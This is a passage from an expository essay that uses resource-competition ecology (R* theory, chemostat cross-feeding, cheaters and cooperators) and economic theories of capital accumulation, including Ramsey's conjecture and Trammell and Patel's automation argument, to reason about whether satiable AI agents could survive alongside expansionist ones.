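| R* for silicate (micromoles per litre) | 3.28 | 0.90 |
| Silicate used per unit of phosphate | 87 | 6.2 |

*Asterionella* can live on much less phosphate than *Cyclotella*, which can live on less silicate. Each species also uses relatively more of the nutrient it needs at a higher level, so the theory predicts that they will coexist when the supply, measured from the crossing point, contains between about 6 and 87 units of silicate per unit of phosphate. *Asterionella* should win above that range and *Cyclotella* below it. Tilman's experiments, at a loss rate of 0.25 per day, closely matched these predictions.

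His model also explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in the two species' relative abundance along a nutrient gradient in Lake Michigan. He had to assume that both species died at the same rate and that nutrient levels in the lake were near equilibrium. This is impressive for a model built on laboratory measurements, but it concerns only two species of algae, and Miller's team found that good tests of this part of the theory were especially scarce.

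According to the theory, more than two species can share two essential resources if supply varies from place to place. In one of Tilman's examples, five species rank in opposite orders as competitors for the two resources. No more than two can coexist at any one supply point, but all five can persist in a habitat with enough variation in supply. If regions differed in the cost of compute or the number of customers, several kinds of AI service could likewise stay in business, as long as compute and customers couldn't move freely between regions.

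### How a winner can create a resource for others

Sometimes a competitor produces the second resource itself. Helling, Vargas and Adams (1987), in *Evolution of Escherichia coli during Growth in a Constant Environment*, started chemostat populations from a single clone and kept them short of glucose. After 765 generations, one population contained two common types and two rare ones, rather than a single type that had replaced the rest. The team could separate the strains and recombine them into stable mixtures. Some types released by-products that the rare types consumed, a relationship called cross-feeding.

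Rosenzweig, Sharp and colleagues (1994), in *Microbial evolution in a simple unstructured environment*, traced the coexistence to differences in what the strains consumed. The strain that was best at taking up glucose broke it down incompletely and released acetate and other by-products, which other strains specialised in consuming.

Yang, Alexander and colleagues (2020) later grew three of the evolved strains alone and in combination (*Fitness and Productivity Increase with Ecotypic Diversity among Escherichia coli Strains*). The table shows the glucose and acetate left at steady state for two of these strains and their ancestor.

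| Culture | Free glucose (micromoles per litre) | Free acetate (micromoles per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1.33 | 54 |
| Glucose specialist | 0.09 | 37 |
| Acetate specialist | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both specialists | 0.10 | 0 |

Each evolved strain left much less glucose than the ancestor, a sign of a lower R*, and displaced it within six to ten generations, as the R* rule predicts. If glucose were the only resource, the rule would also favour the glucose specialist over the acetate specialist, although the difference between them was clear only in a direct comparison. Instead, the two coexisted, settling at a ratio of about nine to one. The acetate specialist lived partly on acetate, the other strain's waste. Removing it also helped the glucose specialist, because acetate slows growth and that strain is especially sensitive to it.

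The third strain was good at using glycerol and related by-products. Together, the three strains produced almost twice the biomass of the ancestor, so cross-feeding increased total biomass as well as the number of surviving strains. Their shares were still very unequal. An AI service that lived on work created by a dominant rival might similarly survive without gaining much influence.

Cross-feeding doesn't always develop. *Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding* cites 15 chemostat experiments, 11 of which had coexisting types. Gudelj, Kinnersley and colleagues (2016), in *Stability of Cross-Feeding Polymorphisms in Microbial Communities*, cite a study in which 6 of 12 populations developed cross-feeding.

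Their own model, fitted to the glucose and acetate specialists, may explain why results differ. When the glucose supply is low, only the glucose specialist persists. When the supply is high, the two can coexist or either can exclude the other, depending on their starting numbers. In one simulation, the acetate specialist established itself when it started at 0.33 per cent of the population but died out when it started at 0.32 per cent. This is partly because both strains can use both resources, so they never stop competing.

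A 2026 experiment led by Eric Ulrich found that even traces of a second resource may be enough for two species to coexist. In *Micromolar concentrations of metabolites enable coexistence of bacterial species in chemostats*, the team grew *Comamonas testosteroni* and *Ochrobactrum anthropi* on a single carbon source. *Ochrobactrum* can't make thiamine (vitamin B1), but *Comamonas* supplied it and the two coexisted. They continued to coexist after the team added thiamine to the medium, although the team had expected *Ochrobactrum* to drive out *Comamonas* once it no longer needed its partner.

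A possible explanation from the team's model is that a tiny amount of another compound can let the weaker competitor survive if it takes up that compound efficiently enough. Chemical analysis and growth tests found growth-enhancing compounds at micromolar levels, both in medium that *Ochrobactrum* had used and in fresh medium. In its post *Two new pre-prints on coexistence!* (2026), the Mitri Lab research group says it expects such contaminants in any minimal medium and warns that competition experiments in batch cultures would probably miss these effects.

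In a companion study, *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species*, those two species and two others all persisted in 31 nutrient conditions, 16 of which provided a single resource. Only one of 27 further conditions, designed to find the limits of coexistence, led to an extinction. All these results come from one set of four species, and the group says other communities may behave differently. But the results show how hard it can be to establish that competitors share only one resource.

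A dominant AI company might create similar opportunities. If it sold standard services to millions of customers, some customers might pay other services to check its output or adapt it to unusual needs. This work could support agents that would lose a contest for the company's main business, including agents with limited wants.

### When a separate resource stops protecting

A separate resource protects a satiable agent only as long as an expansionist can't switch to it or buy it. The capped agent E dies out when it shares one pool of jobs with the uncapped agent F. If E also had a pool of jobs that F couldn't do, it could keep its 2 units there indefinitely. But if F learned to do those jobs and had the same R* for them as for the jobs it already does, it would exclude E there too.

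Even a frugal agent can be driven out by a rival with another source of income, because that income sustains the rival while it depletes the resource they share. Suppose E can do the jobs in two pools equally well, while F can do only those in the second. The supply levels are 20 and 10. E breaks even when the free jobs in both pools add up to 0.526. If it takes jobs from each pool in proportion to the number free there, it leaves 0.351 in the first and 0.175 in the second. F needs 0.25 in the second pool, so it dies out even though its R* is less than half of E's. If both pools had a supply level of 20, E would leave 0.263 in each, and F would just survive.

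Tilman's analysis shows that a second resource does little to protect the weaker competitor when both competitors can use both resources. If they treat the resources as fully interchangeable and consume them in proportion to their abundance, both use them in the same ratio. The range of supply ratios that allows coexistence then shrinks to what he calls an "infinitely thin line", so in practice one competitor wins.

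A rival's ability to switch resources may change over time. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, but *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that evolved this ability in one population of a long-running experiment. Bacteria may need a rare series of mutations to use a new resource, whereas a general-purpose AI model might need only some extra training or new instructions to take over a specialist's work.

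An expansionist that can't learn to do the work might buy the business that does it, or outbid a modest agent for the computing capacity it relies on. Customers who insist on a particular provider, or laws that reserve some work for certain kinds of agent, could protect the modest agent for longer.

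## Who ends up owning the capital in an economy

An expansionist needs capital to buy a rival's business or outbid the rival for computing power. Capital includes machines, buildings, software and anything else, apart from labour, that helps to produce goods and services. One result from economists' theory of who accumulates capital closely resembles the R* rule.

### Ramsey's conjecture

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) imagined families that live forever and differ only in their impatience rate, the percentage by which they discount a benefit for each year of waiting. He thought it ethically indefensible to discount future enjoyment, but he wanted to know what would happen if people did it to different degrees. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, with the thrifty having everything they could want and the rest living at the subsistence level.

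The result economists now call Ramsey's conjecture is more extreme, because it drops his upper limit on what the thrifty want. It says that in the long run, only the most patient household still owns any capital. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, names three later works that confirmed the conjecture. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, and Bewley (1982) treated time as a series of separate periods, while Mitra and Sorger (2013) treated it as continuous.

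Suppose a household spends the same amount every year and is deciding whether to save an extra £100. If its impatience rate is 5 per cent, it values £105 next year as much as £100 today, so it gains from saving only if the return is above 5 per cent. A household with an impatience rate of 2 per cent gains at any return above 2 per cent.

| Return on capital | Patient household (2%) | Impatient household (5%) |
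|---|---|---|
| 6% | Saves | Saves |
| 5% | Saves | Holds steady |
| 3% | Saves | Runs down its capital |
| 2% | Holds steady | Runs down its capital |

Saving lowers the return on capital, because each extra machine adds less than the last when the number of workers stays the same. Suppose the return in per cent is 100 divided by the total units of capital, so it is 5 per cent at 20 units and 2 per cent at 50. If every household is impatient, saving stops at 20 units. A patient household that arrives at this point keeps saving, even if it starts with very little. As total capital grows, the return drops below 5 per cent and the impatient households start to spend what they own. The process ends when the patient household owns all 50 units and the return is 2 per cent.

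The return on capital corresponds to the level of free resource, and the impatience rate corresponds to R*. Just as F left too little of the resource for E to survive, the patient household's saving pushes the return too low for the others to think capital worth keeping.

The process is slow. Economists often assume that each doubling of a household's spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. Each year, a household then spends a share of its wealth, including the value of its future wages, equal to its impatience rate. Suppose two households start with equal wealth, and the impatient one spends 5 per cent of its wealth a year while the patient one spends 2 per cent. The patient household's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year relative to the other's, whatever the return. It becomes the bigger spender after about 31 years, and has 90 per cent of their combined wealth after 73 years and 99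 per cent after 153. Ramsey also thought that an economy might need centuries to reach equilibrium.

A household can survive losing its capital. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, note that an impatient person in their model who lives long enough will run out of savings and live on wages. An AI agent could do the same if it earned enough to rent its computing power. Running out of savings isn't necessarily a mistake for the impatient household, since it preferred to spend early.

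### Low costs, low spending and limited wants

In everyday language, a frugal person is someone who spends little on themselves. In Ramsey's theory, this kind of frugality supports expansion. The household that spends only 2 per cent of its wealth each year ends up owning everything because it reinvests the rest. The question about AI agents therefore involves three traits:

- An agent with low running costs can keep its capital working on a small income.
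- An agent with low consumption takes little out of the business for any purpose other than growth.
- An agent with limited wants stops growing once it has enough.

Low running costs and low consumption both help an agent hold on to capital when returns are poor. If each agent operates only the machines it owns, it breaks even when the return before running costs equals its running costs plus its impatience rate. All figures below are yearly percentages of the value of the agent's capital.

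| Agent | Running costs | Impatience rate | Break-even return before running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient but impatient | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Wasteful but patient | 6% | 2% | 8% |

The wasteful agent wins unless the efficient one cuts its running costs below 3 per cent or reinvests more. An AI company with the cheapest models could likewise lose to a less efficient rival if its owners took out the profits while the rival's owners reinvested theirs. An AI agent that people might call modest because it has no taste for comfort could still be unusually determined to expand.

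In Ramsey's original version, limited wants have a different effect. He assumed that every family would reach "bliss" at some finite income, after which more money would not make it better off. Families whose impatience rate is below the return all reach that income and stop accumulating. Several thrifty families with different impatience rates can then persist, and the return can stay above all of those rates, much like the capped F and the capped E, which could share a vessel.

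One very patient family with no such limit would disrupt this arrangement. As it accumulated capital, the return on capital would fall, and the other families' incomes would drop below the bliss level. Any family with an impatience rate above the new return would then run down its capital.

If the most patient household has limited wants, the less patient household also survives. Suppose the patient household in the example stops saving at 10 units of capital. The impatient household saves until total capital reaches 20 units, where the return is 5 per cent, and so owns the other 10. A ceiling on F let E survive in the same way.

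A household with limited wants may still save a large share of its income until it reaches its limit. In Ramsey's illustration, where families don't discount the future and reach bliss at £5,000 a year, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 of it. Someone who saw only that family's early accounts could not tell it from an expansionist one.

### When several owners persist

Several households can also keep capital if something gradually slows their saving. In Lucas and Stokey's 1984 model, people become less patient as they grow richer. A household's wealth therefore slows its own growth, which is the economic counterpart of self-limitation.

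Suppose the patient household's impatience rate starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each unit of capital it owns. At a return of 5 per cent, it stops saving at 15 units, and the household with a constant impatience rate of 5 per cent owns the other 5 units. If the patient household's rate rose by only 0.1 points per unit, it would keep saving until it had about 23 units. The return would then be 4.3 per cent, too low for the other household to keep any capital. For both to remain owners in this example, the patient household's rate has to rise by more than 0.15 points per unit, just as crowding among microbes has to be strong enough for competitors to coexist.

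Andolfatto and Redekop doubt that people behave this way, since they see no tendency for those who have accumulated wealth to save less as they grow richer. Hayashi cites research that links patience to higher social and economic status, and presents a model in which households can invest in patience, for example through education. Households that start above a threshold become more patient and save more, while those below it stop investing in patience, so the gap between rich and poor widens. Growing richer doesn't seem to reliably slow people's accumulation of wealth, so a developer who wanted it to slow an AI agent's accumulation would probably have to design the agent that way.

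Mortality is a more plausible explanation for the number of owners in the real world. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, a fixed fraction of people die each year and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is drawn at random. Very patient people often have less patient heirs, which breaks up large fortunes. People in the model also discount for their own deaths, so someone with an impatience rate of 2 per cent and a 1 per cent yearly risk of death needs a return of about 3 per cent to save, rather than 2 per cent. An AI agent that expected its developer to shut it down might discount the future for the same reason, but one whose successors shared its goals might not.

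Population growth can have a similar effect. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy in which new households keep arriving with no capital. For capital per person to hold steady, existing owners must keep accumulating, so the return has to stay above the most patient households' impatience rate. If it is also above the rate of a less patient group, that group saves too. The paper finds that the economy can settle into a state where only the most patient own capital or one where others own some as well. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move it from the first state to the second.

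The economy may also never settle. Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed discrete-time examples in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. These are counterexamples to the claim that the economy always approaches Ramsey's outcome, much as predator-prey cycles are exceptions to simple competitive exclusion.

Evidence for Ramsey's conjecture is much weaker than evidence for the R* rule, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on households for 150 years. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the public stock held by households, and the poorest half owned 1 per cent. Ownership is very unequal, but far from concentrated in the single owner the conjecture describes, and many people with savings are not especially patient. The conjecture is more useful for showing how differences in saving tend to shift ownership than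 for predicting who will own what.

### Accurate beliefs as well as patience

Investors also have to decide where to put their money, and bad forecasts can cost them as much as high spending can. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) ask whether markets transfer wealth to people with more accurate beliefs. They prove that if people can trade on every possible future event, only discount factors (a measure of patience) and beliefs determine who survives in the long run, not attitudes to risk. When markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can matter, and people with better beliefs may not win.

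Mistaken beliefs and impatience can be compared by how fast each shrinks an investor's relative wealth. Suppose that each year is equally likely to be good for chipmakers or for power companies, and that two investors are equally patient. One knows the odds, while the other puts the chance of a chip year at 60 per cent. If each splits their bets in proportion to the odds they believe, the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 1.2 in a chip year and by 0.8 in a power year. After one year of each, it is 0.96 of its original level, a loss of about 2 per cent a year.

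An investor with an impatience rate of 2 per cent could make this mistake and still outlast a well-informed rival with a rate of 5 per cent. But if the patient investor put the chance at 65 per cent, the loss would be about 4.6 per cent a year, which is more than the 3 percentage points gained from patience. An AI agent that forecast markets well could therefore spend more than its rivals and still gain on them.

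In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley warn against taking the biological comparison too far. They describe their models as "distinctly not biological" and say it is hard to identify the market's equivalent of a species or a gene. Households in these models plan ahead, whereas algae respond only to current conditions. An expected tax or shutdown can therefore change who saves today, an effect the R* model lacks.

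### Firms that break even and firms that stop growing

For firms, the price of what they sell can act as the resource. A firm's break-even price just covers its costs, including the return its investors require. When the market price is above this level, firms expand and new ones enter, and their extra output pushes the price down. If anyone can enter with the best available method, the market price falls to the lowest break-even price, and every firm with a higher break-even price eventually closes.

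Suppose some AI services can translate a document for $6, including the return on capital, while others need $8. If the $6 services expand freely, the price falls to $6 and the others go out of business. If the $6 services limit themselves to 200 of the 1,000 documents customers want translated each day, the price stays at $8 and the costlier services handle the other 800. The cheaper services then make $2 of extra profit on each document but don't drive the others out of business.

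Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profits, because firms that behaved this way would prosper and gain the resources to expand. According to *Special Issue Introduction*, an article on evolutionary ideas in business strategy, Armen Alchian had made the milder claim that selection favours firms that do better than their rivals, even if they fall short of the best possible behaviour.

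Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) was an early and detailed examination of the selection argument. Selection works only if efficient firms use their resources to expand. An efficient firm that pays all its profits to its owners, or whose founder is happy with one office, does not put increasing pressure on less efficient rivals. Friedman's argument and the R* rule therefore both require successful competitors to keep growing.

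In one model, maximising profit makes a firm stop growing, even though its investors would always like more money. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, consider firms whose earnings vary at random and which go bankrupt when their capital runs out. They define profit as the payments investors can expect over time, with later payments discounted. Each addition to a firm's capital brings a smaller benefit, so once its capital reaches a certain level, the firm does better for its investors by paying out further earnings than by keeping them.

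This ceiling makes the firm almost certain to fail eventually, because each time the firm reaches it, there is some chance that a run of losses will wipe out all its capital. A firm that regularly pays out less than it earns on average can survive for ever, because its reserves tend to grow. Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost all the survivors after a long time will be firms that did not maximise profits.

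We can use their model to estimate how serious the danger is. Suppose a firm earns an average of $2 million a year, with a standard deviation of $3 million, and its earnings don't depend on its size. If its investors discount at 5 per cent a year, the best ceiling is about $12.1 million, and a firm that starts there lasts an average of about 240 years. If it instead paid out a steady $1 million a year and kept the rest, it would have a 93 per cent chance of never failing. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the best ceiling would be $16.5 million and the average lifetime about 1,740 years.

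So a satiable agent need not be fragile in practice. With a ceiling of $25 million, the same firm would last about 75,000 years on average, far longer than the market is likely to stay the same. An agent that wants to stay small needs larger reserves than its daily work requires, but it can hold them without continually expanding.

Dutta and Radner's result also depends on how investors choose between firms. Firms that don't maximise profits can raise money only because the most productive firms can offer investors the market return and still have money left over. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would have reason to fund only profit-maximising copies. Firms that can cheaply raise new money after losses could also survive much longer.

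Other models predict different winners. Blume and Easley (2002) find in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* that when firms grow by investing their own earnings, only profit-maximising firms survive, although the economy as a whole ends up inefficient. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may improve its chances of survival by giving up some profit if this hurts its rivals more. For example, it might sell below cost until its rivals close. Profit therefore seems an unreliable guide to survival unless we also know what firms do with it and how they can harm one another.

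### If automation keeps returns high

Ramsey's result requires accumulation to lower the return on capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI could stop this from happening. Thomas Piketty had claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. A person with only two hands gains less from a third hammer than from the first two, so accumulation lowered returns and raised wages.

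If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit the return on capital. The return might then stay high however much people saved. In resource-ratio theory, the return corresponds to the resource level, and nobody could draw it down far enough to exclude anyone else.

Suppose the return stays at 30 per cent a year, and three households start with equal wealth. Two have the impatience rates used earlier, and each spends that percentage of its wealth every year. The third spends all its income, so its capital never grows. With continuous compounding, the results after 20 years are as follows.

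| Household | Growth of wealth per year | Wealth after 20 years (start = 1) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 28% | 270 | 64% |
| Impatient | 25% | 148 | 35% |
| Satiable | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

No household loses its capital, but their shares diverge, much as those of F and E did when supply kept growing. The satiable household can still spend 30 per cent of its original wealth every year, so it may live very well, but it has almost no influence left over what the economy produces. High returns make differences in patience fairly unimportant in the first decades, but they open an enormous gap between households that keep growing their capital and those that do not.

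Trammell and Patel expect ownership to pass to those who start out richest, save most and invest with the right amount of risk. For the right amount of risk, they refer to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and balances fast growth against the danger of ruin. They also stress the ability to stick to a plan. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes, but an AI system or a well-designed trust might keep reinvesting indefinitely. Starting wealth matters because large investors can buy into promising private companies that small savers can't reach. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen to 19 per cent, from 8 per cent in 2000.

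In the past, a household without capital could live on its wages. If full automation made wages a tiny part of total income, one generation that spent its inheritance could leave its descendants permanently behind. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, and also discuss a minimum rate of spending. In the example above, requiring everyone to spend at least 5 per cent of their wealth each year would remove the patient household's advantage over the impatient one, but the satiable household's share would still collapse.

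### Disputes over the automation argument

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the argument involves several easily confused questions, including how well machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year. If the return before wear fell to 31 per cent as chips accumulated and then stayed there, the net return would be 1 per cent, too low for even the patient household to keep saving. So even if machines replace workers perfectly, capital can accumulate without limit only if the machines also produce enough to cover their own replacement and compensate their owners for delaying consumption.

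Falling prices create a similar problem. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell imagined an economy in which each robot could turn into 100 robots within a year. Measured in robots, the return would be almost 10,000 per cent. But if the price of a robot fell by 99 per cent that year, the owner could buy no more live ballet performances than before. A household that wanted things like live ballet would therefore have little reason to save, but an agent that wanted robots for their own sake would have a strong reason to.

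The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and took part in the same interview, objected that people rarely want wealth without limit. If most owners had enough capital, returns would fall and they would spend more. Great industrialists, for example, have often ended up building libraries. Trammell replied that a few exceptions would be enough, because people who always want more capital save more and eventually own most of it. He thinks that such people have existed throughout history, but that their heirs or foundations spent the money.

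Imas is probably right about most people, but Trammell's argument requires only that a few owners differ. The argument is more convincing for AI agents than for humans, because an agent need not grow old or hand its wealth to less determined heirs. Its weak point is that a small difference in saving would take a long time to decide who owns the economy, and taxes, confiscation or a bad investment could interrupt the process long before then.

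Today's rich might not end up owning the capital. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay argued that AI systems probably would, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AI systems would be better informed about them. This argument depends on accurate beliefs as well as saving, and Blume and Easley's theorem gives it some support. But better forecasts make an AI system rich only if it can keep the profits. If it invests for a human owner, the profits go to the owner.

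The economy Trammell and Patel describe is still some way off. Trammell pointed out in the interview that capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50 per cent, counting all the labour that goes into components and machinery. If a product were fully automated, that share would approach 100 per cent.

Even then, returns might not stay high for ever, because machines need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5 per cent of global income today and think their share could remain low for a long time. They expect it to approach 100 per cent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Adding more machines would then bring little extra income, and Ramsey's mechanism could start to work again. If it did, low running costs and patience would decide who kept their capital, but the competitors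 would start from the very unequal shares that years of high returns had produced.

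## How ownership, scale and copying change the result

F drove E out by lowering the level of a resource they shared, which it couldn't have done if E had owned a supply that F couldn't reach. The basic model also assumes that each competitor's needs are fixed and that competitors can't copy each other. Each of these assumptions could fail for AI agents, which can own resources, reduce their own needs and copy each other's designs.

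### When some take the resource first

Qi, DeMalach and colleagues (2019), in *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation*, changed the model so that one species draws on the supply first and the next receives only what is left. They call this pre-emption. Trees pre-empt light, and the herbs beneath them live on what gets through the leaves. Similarly, a company might have first use of a data centre's machines while other AI agents rent whatever it leaves idle.

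Suppose E takes first and nothing else changes from the original contest. E grows until it has drawn its resource down to 0.526, as it would without F. The supply level for F is then 0.526 instead of 20. F needs only 0.25, so it survives, but the difference supports a population of 0.28 units. The table also shows what happens when F takes first, and when the first taker stops growing at 2 units.

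| First taker | Size of first taker | Size of second taker |
|---|---|---|
| E | 19.47 | 0.28 (F) |
| F | 19.75 | 0 (E) |
| E with a ceiling of 2 | 2 | 17.75 (F) |
| F with a ceiling of 2 | 2 | 17.47 (E) |

In a shared vessel, F ends up as the entire population, but here E keeps almost 99 per cent of the combined population if it has first access. The third row matters most for satiable agents. A capped E dies out when it shares a pool with an uncapped F, but with first access it keeps its 2 units, because F cannot lower the level of resource that E encounters. A capped agent with first access can therefore survive even if it needs a lot of resource to run.

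For species without ceilings, Qi and colleagues prove that a later taker survives only if its R* is lower than that of the species ahead of it. Low needs still help a species survive, but they no longer bring it a large share. Extra supply goes entirely to the first taker. If the supply level doubled to 40, E would have 39.47 units and F would still have 0.28.

In theory, any number of species could coexist by living on one another's leftovers, each with a lower R* than the one before, but a small difference in R* supports only a small population, which a run of bad luck could wipe out. The team therefore expect this kind of coexistence to matter more between very different species, such as trees and herbs, than among similar ones. AI agents that run similar models on similar chips might differ too little for later ones to live on the leftovers of earlier ones.

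Most real competition falls between equal access and a strict queue. Ecologists call competition size-asymmetric when larger individuals get a more than proportional share of a resource for their size. One model makes each competitor's share proportional to its size raised to a power, θ (theta). A competitor twice as large as another gets twice as much if θ is 1 and four times as much if θ is 2.

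At period 6 of the original contest, E had 18.8 units of population and F had 0.7. If they divided the inflow of 2 units per period with θ at 1, F would get about 0.07 units, roughly what it needs to replace its losses. With θ at 2, F would get less than 0.003 units and would soon disappear. The British ecologist Philip Grime built a rival to Tilman's theory on the assumption that larger plants take a disproportionate share of resources in this way, and concluded that fast growth and large size would win. A large AI company that gets discounts or priority from chip makers has the same sort of advantage.

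### What property protects

Ownership can protect an agent even if it doesn't reach the resource first. Suppose a wall separates off a tenth of the vessel, with its own inflow and outflow, and E owns that part. E can keep 1.95 units there indefinitely. If F owned that part instead, F could keep 1.98. The difference in R* decided the whole contest in the shared vessel, but here it would only let F keep 1.4 per cent more than E.

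But a wall preserves the shares that exist when it goes up, so its timing matters a great deal. If a regulator had divided the vessel in proportion to population at period 6, E would have received more than 96 per cent of it. At period 54, each would have received half, and at period 139, F would have received 99 per cent. Secure property protects a small, satiable owner, but it can also make an expansionist's early lead permanent.

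Owners also have reasons to rent out what they own. If F can earn more from a machine than E can, it can offer E a rent higher than E's own profit. An E that wanted as much money as possible would accept, and F would run the machine while E still owned it. A satiable owner can refuse the rent and stay in business on a lower income, as long as it can pay for electricity and any tax on the machine.

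These protections last only while someone enforces them. The model doesn't include force, sabotage, or the defenses that agents could build up because they fear either.

### Why waste can pay in a shared pool

When competitors share a resource, they may do better by using it wastefully. Yeast cells are the standard example. A yeast cell can get about 18 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, from one molecule of glucose by burning it completely through respiration, but only 2 by turning it into alcohol through fermentation. Yet when sugar is abundant, baker's yeast ferments even if it has plenty of oxygen for respiration.

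Pfeiffer and Morley (2014), in *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect*, argue that cells most likely ferment sugar because doing so lets them produce energy faster. A cell can respire only so much sugar per hour. If more is available, it can ferment the rest for extra energy, although it then gets less energy per molecule of sugar on average.

Suppose 100 cells share 30,000 units of glucose. A thrifty cell respires 10 units an hour and makes 180 units of ATP. A wasteful cell respires the same amount and also ferments 40 more units an hour, making 260 units of ATP in total.

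| Cells sharing the sugar | How long it lasts | ATP per thrifty cell | ATP per wasteful cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thrifty | 30 hours | 5,400 | – |
| 99 thrifty, 1 wasteful | 28.8 hours | 5,192 | 7,500 |
| 100 wasteful | 6 hours | – | 1,560 |

One cell gains a lot by becoming wasteful, because the other 99 bear most of the loss. If every cell becomes wasteful, each gets less than a third of the ATP it got before. For this reason, *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) describes the slow, high-yield method as a form of cooperation. It argues that this method could evolve where organisms live in separate patches. If each cell in the example had its own 300 units of glucose, a thrifty cell would still get 5,400 units of ATP, while a wasteful one would get only 1,560, though sooner.

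A company whose AI agents share a pool of free computing time could have the same problem. An agent that ran twenty attempts at every job and submitted the first success would finish sooner than a careful one and might win more work. If the company charged each agent for the time it used, the agent making extra attempts would need more paid work to break even, so its R* would be higher, at least when paid work is the limiting resource.

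Fast, wasteful users don't always win, even in a shared pool. The example assumes plentiful sugar. Wortel, Bosdriesz and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat*, modelled respiring and fermenting yeast in a vessel where sugar can become scarce. The respirers grew better on scarce sugar, and the fermenters had the higher maximum growth rate, much like F and E.

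The respirers won at low flow rates and washed out at high ones. In between, both could persist if the incoming solution contained enough sugar. The fermenters then produced enough alcohol to slow their own growth, but the alcohol didn't affect the respirers in the model. The respirers won at low flow rates because they grew well on scarce sugar, and saving sugar was a side effect.

The team had adjusted the burden respiration places on the cell so that the model's switch between the two methods matched experiments on real yeast, so the existence of a switch is not an independent prediction. Evolution experiments offer a better test. Wortel and colleagues cite several at low flow rates in which microbes moved to full respiration and their yield rose, as the model predicts. However, the review *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* cites two in which yeast kept in a chemostat for a long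 time evolved faster growth and a lower yield.

### Competitors that pay for what others use

An agent can also put itself at a disadvantage by using its own resources to make something that its rivals use without contributing. De Leenheer, Schuster and Smith (2018), in *Strong cooperation or tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, considered bacteria that cannot digest their food until an enzyme breaks it down. Cooperators use part of their intake to make the enzyme, which they release into the vessel. Cheaters make none but eat the digested food.

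An earlier paper from the group, *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, proved that if the two types are otherwise identical, even a tiny number of cheaters eventually drives both extinct. Cheaters have the lower R* because they put no resources into making the enzyme, so they can survive on less of the digested food. The ratio of cooperators to cheaters therefore keeps falling until there is too little enzyme to digest enough food for either type.

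Under the 2018 theorem, the cheaters always die out if a cooperator has the lower break-even level even after using part of its intake to make the enzyme. In one example, the cooperator uses a fifth of its intake this way. If it took up food only as well as the cheater does, its break-even level would be 0.0167, above the cheater's 0.0125. But it takes up scarce food better, which lowers its level to 0.0066. A higher yield would not have helped, because yield doesn't affect the break-even level here either.

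Cooperators with a low break-even level can still die out if there are too few of them to keep up the supply of enzyme. In a simulation with these numbers that started with 0.10 units of cooperators and 0.55 of cheaters, both groups died out. When it started with 0.34 units of cooperators and 0.10 of cheaters, only the cheaters died out. The two runs also started with different amounts of food and enzyme.

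*Putting theory to the test* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster, 2024) looked for the collapse in real bacteria. The researchers fed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which it can digest only with enzymes it releases. In two chemostats with only cooperators, the populations dipped when the flow began and then held steady. The researchers started four other chemostats with one cheater in every ten cells, let the cells grow for about two days and then turned on the flow.

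After about eight days of flow, the bacteria in three of the four mixed cultures had become too scarce to detect. Density in the fourth had dropped to about a sixth of the level in the cultures without cheaters. This is strong evidence that free riding can destroy a population, although it comes from only four mixed cultures. The experiment did not test whether a lower break-even level would have saved the cooperators.

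Cheaters reached about 80 per cent of the population in three of the cultures, more than the team's model had predicted. Lynn and colleagues suspected that faster-growing cheaters had evolved during the experiment, so they isolated nine candidates. Eight did better than the original cheater when grown with cooperators. Cultures that started with only cooperators also produced new cheaters within days, and these made up 3 to 5 per cent of the bacteria by the end.

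Cooperators do better when they keep some of the benefit for themselves. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes an experiment on yeast that releases an enzyme to break down table sugar. A cell captures only about 1 per cent of the simple sugars it produces, and the rest drifts to other cells. Even so, producers and cheaters coexisted in most trials.

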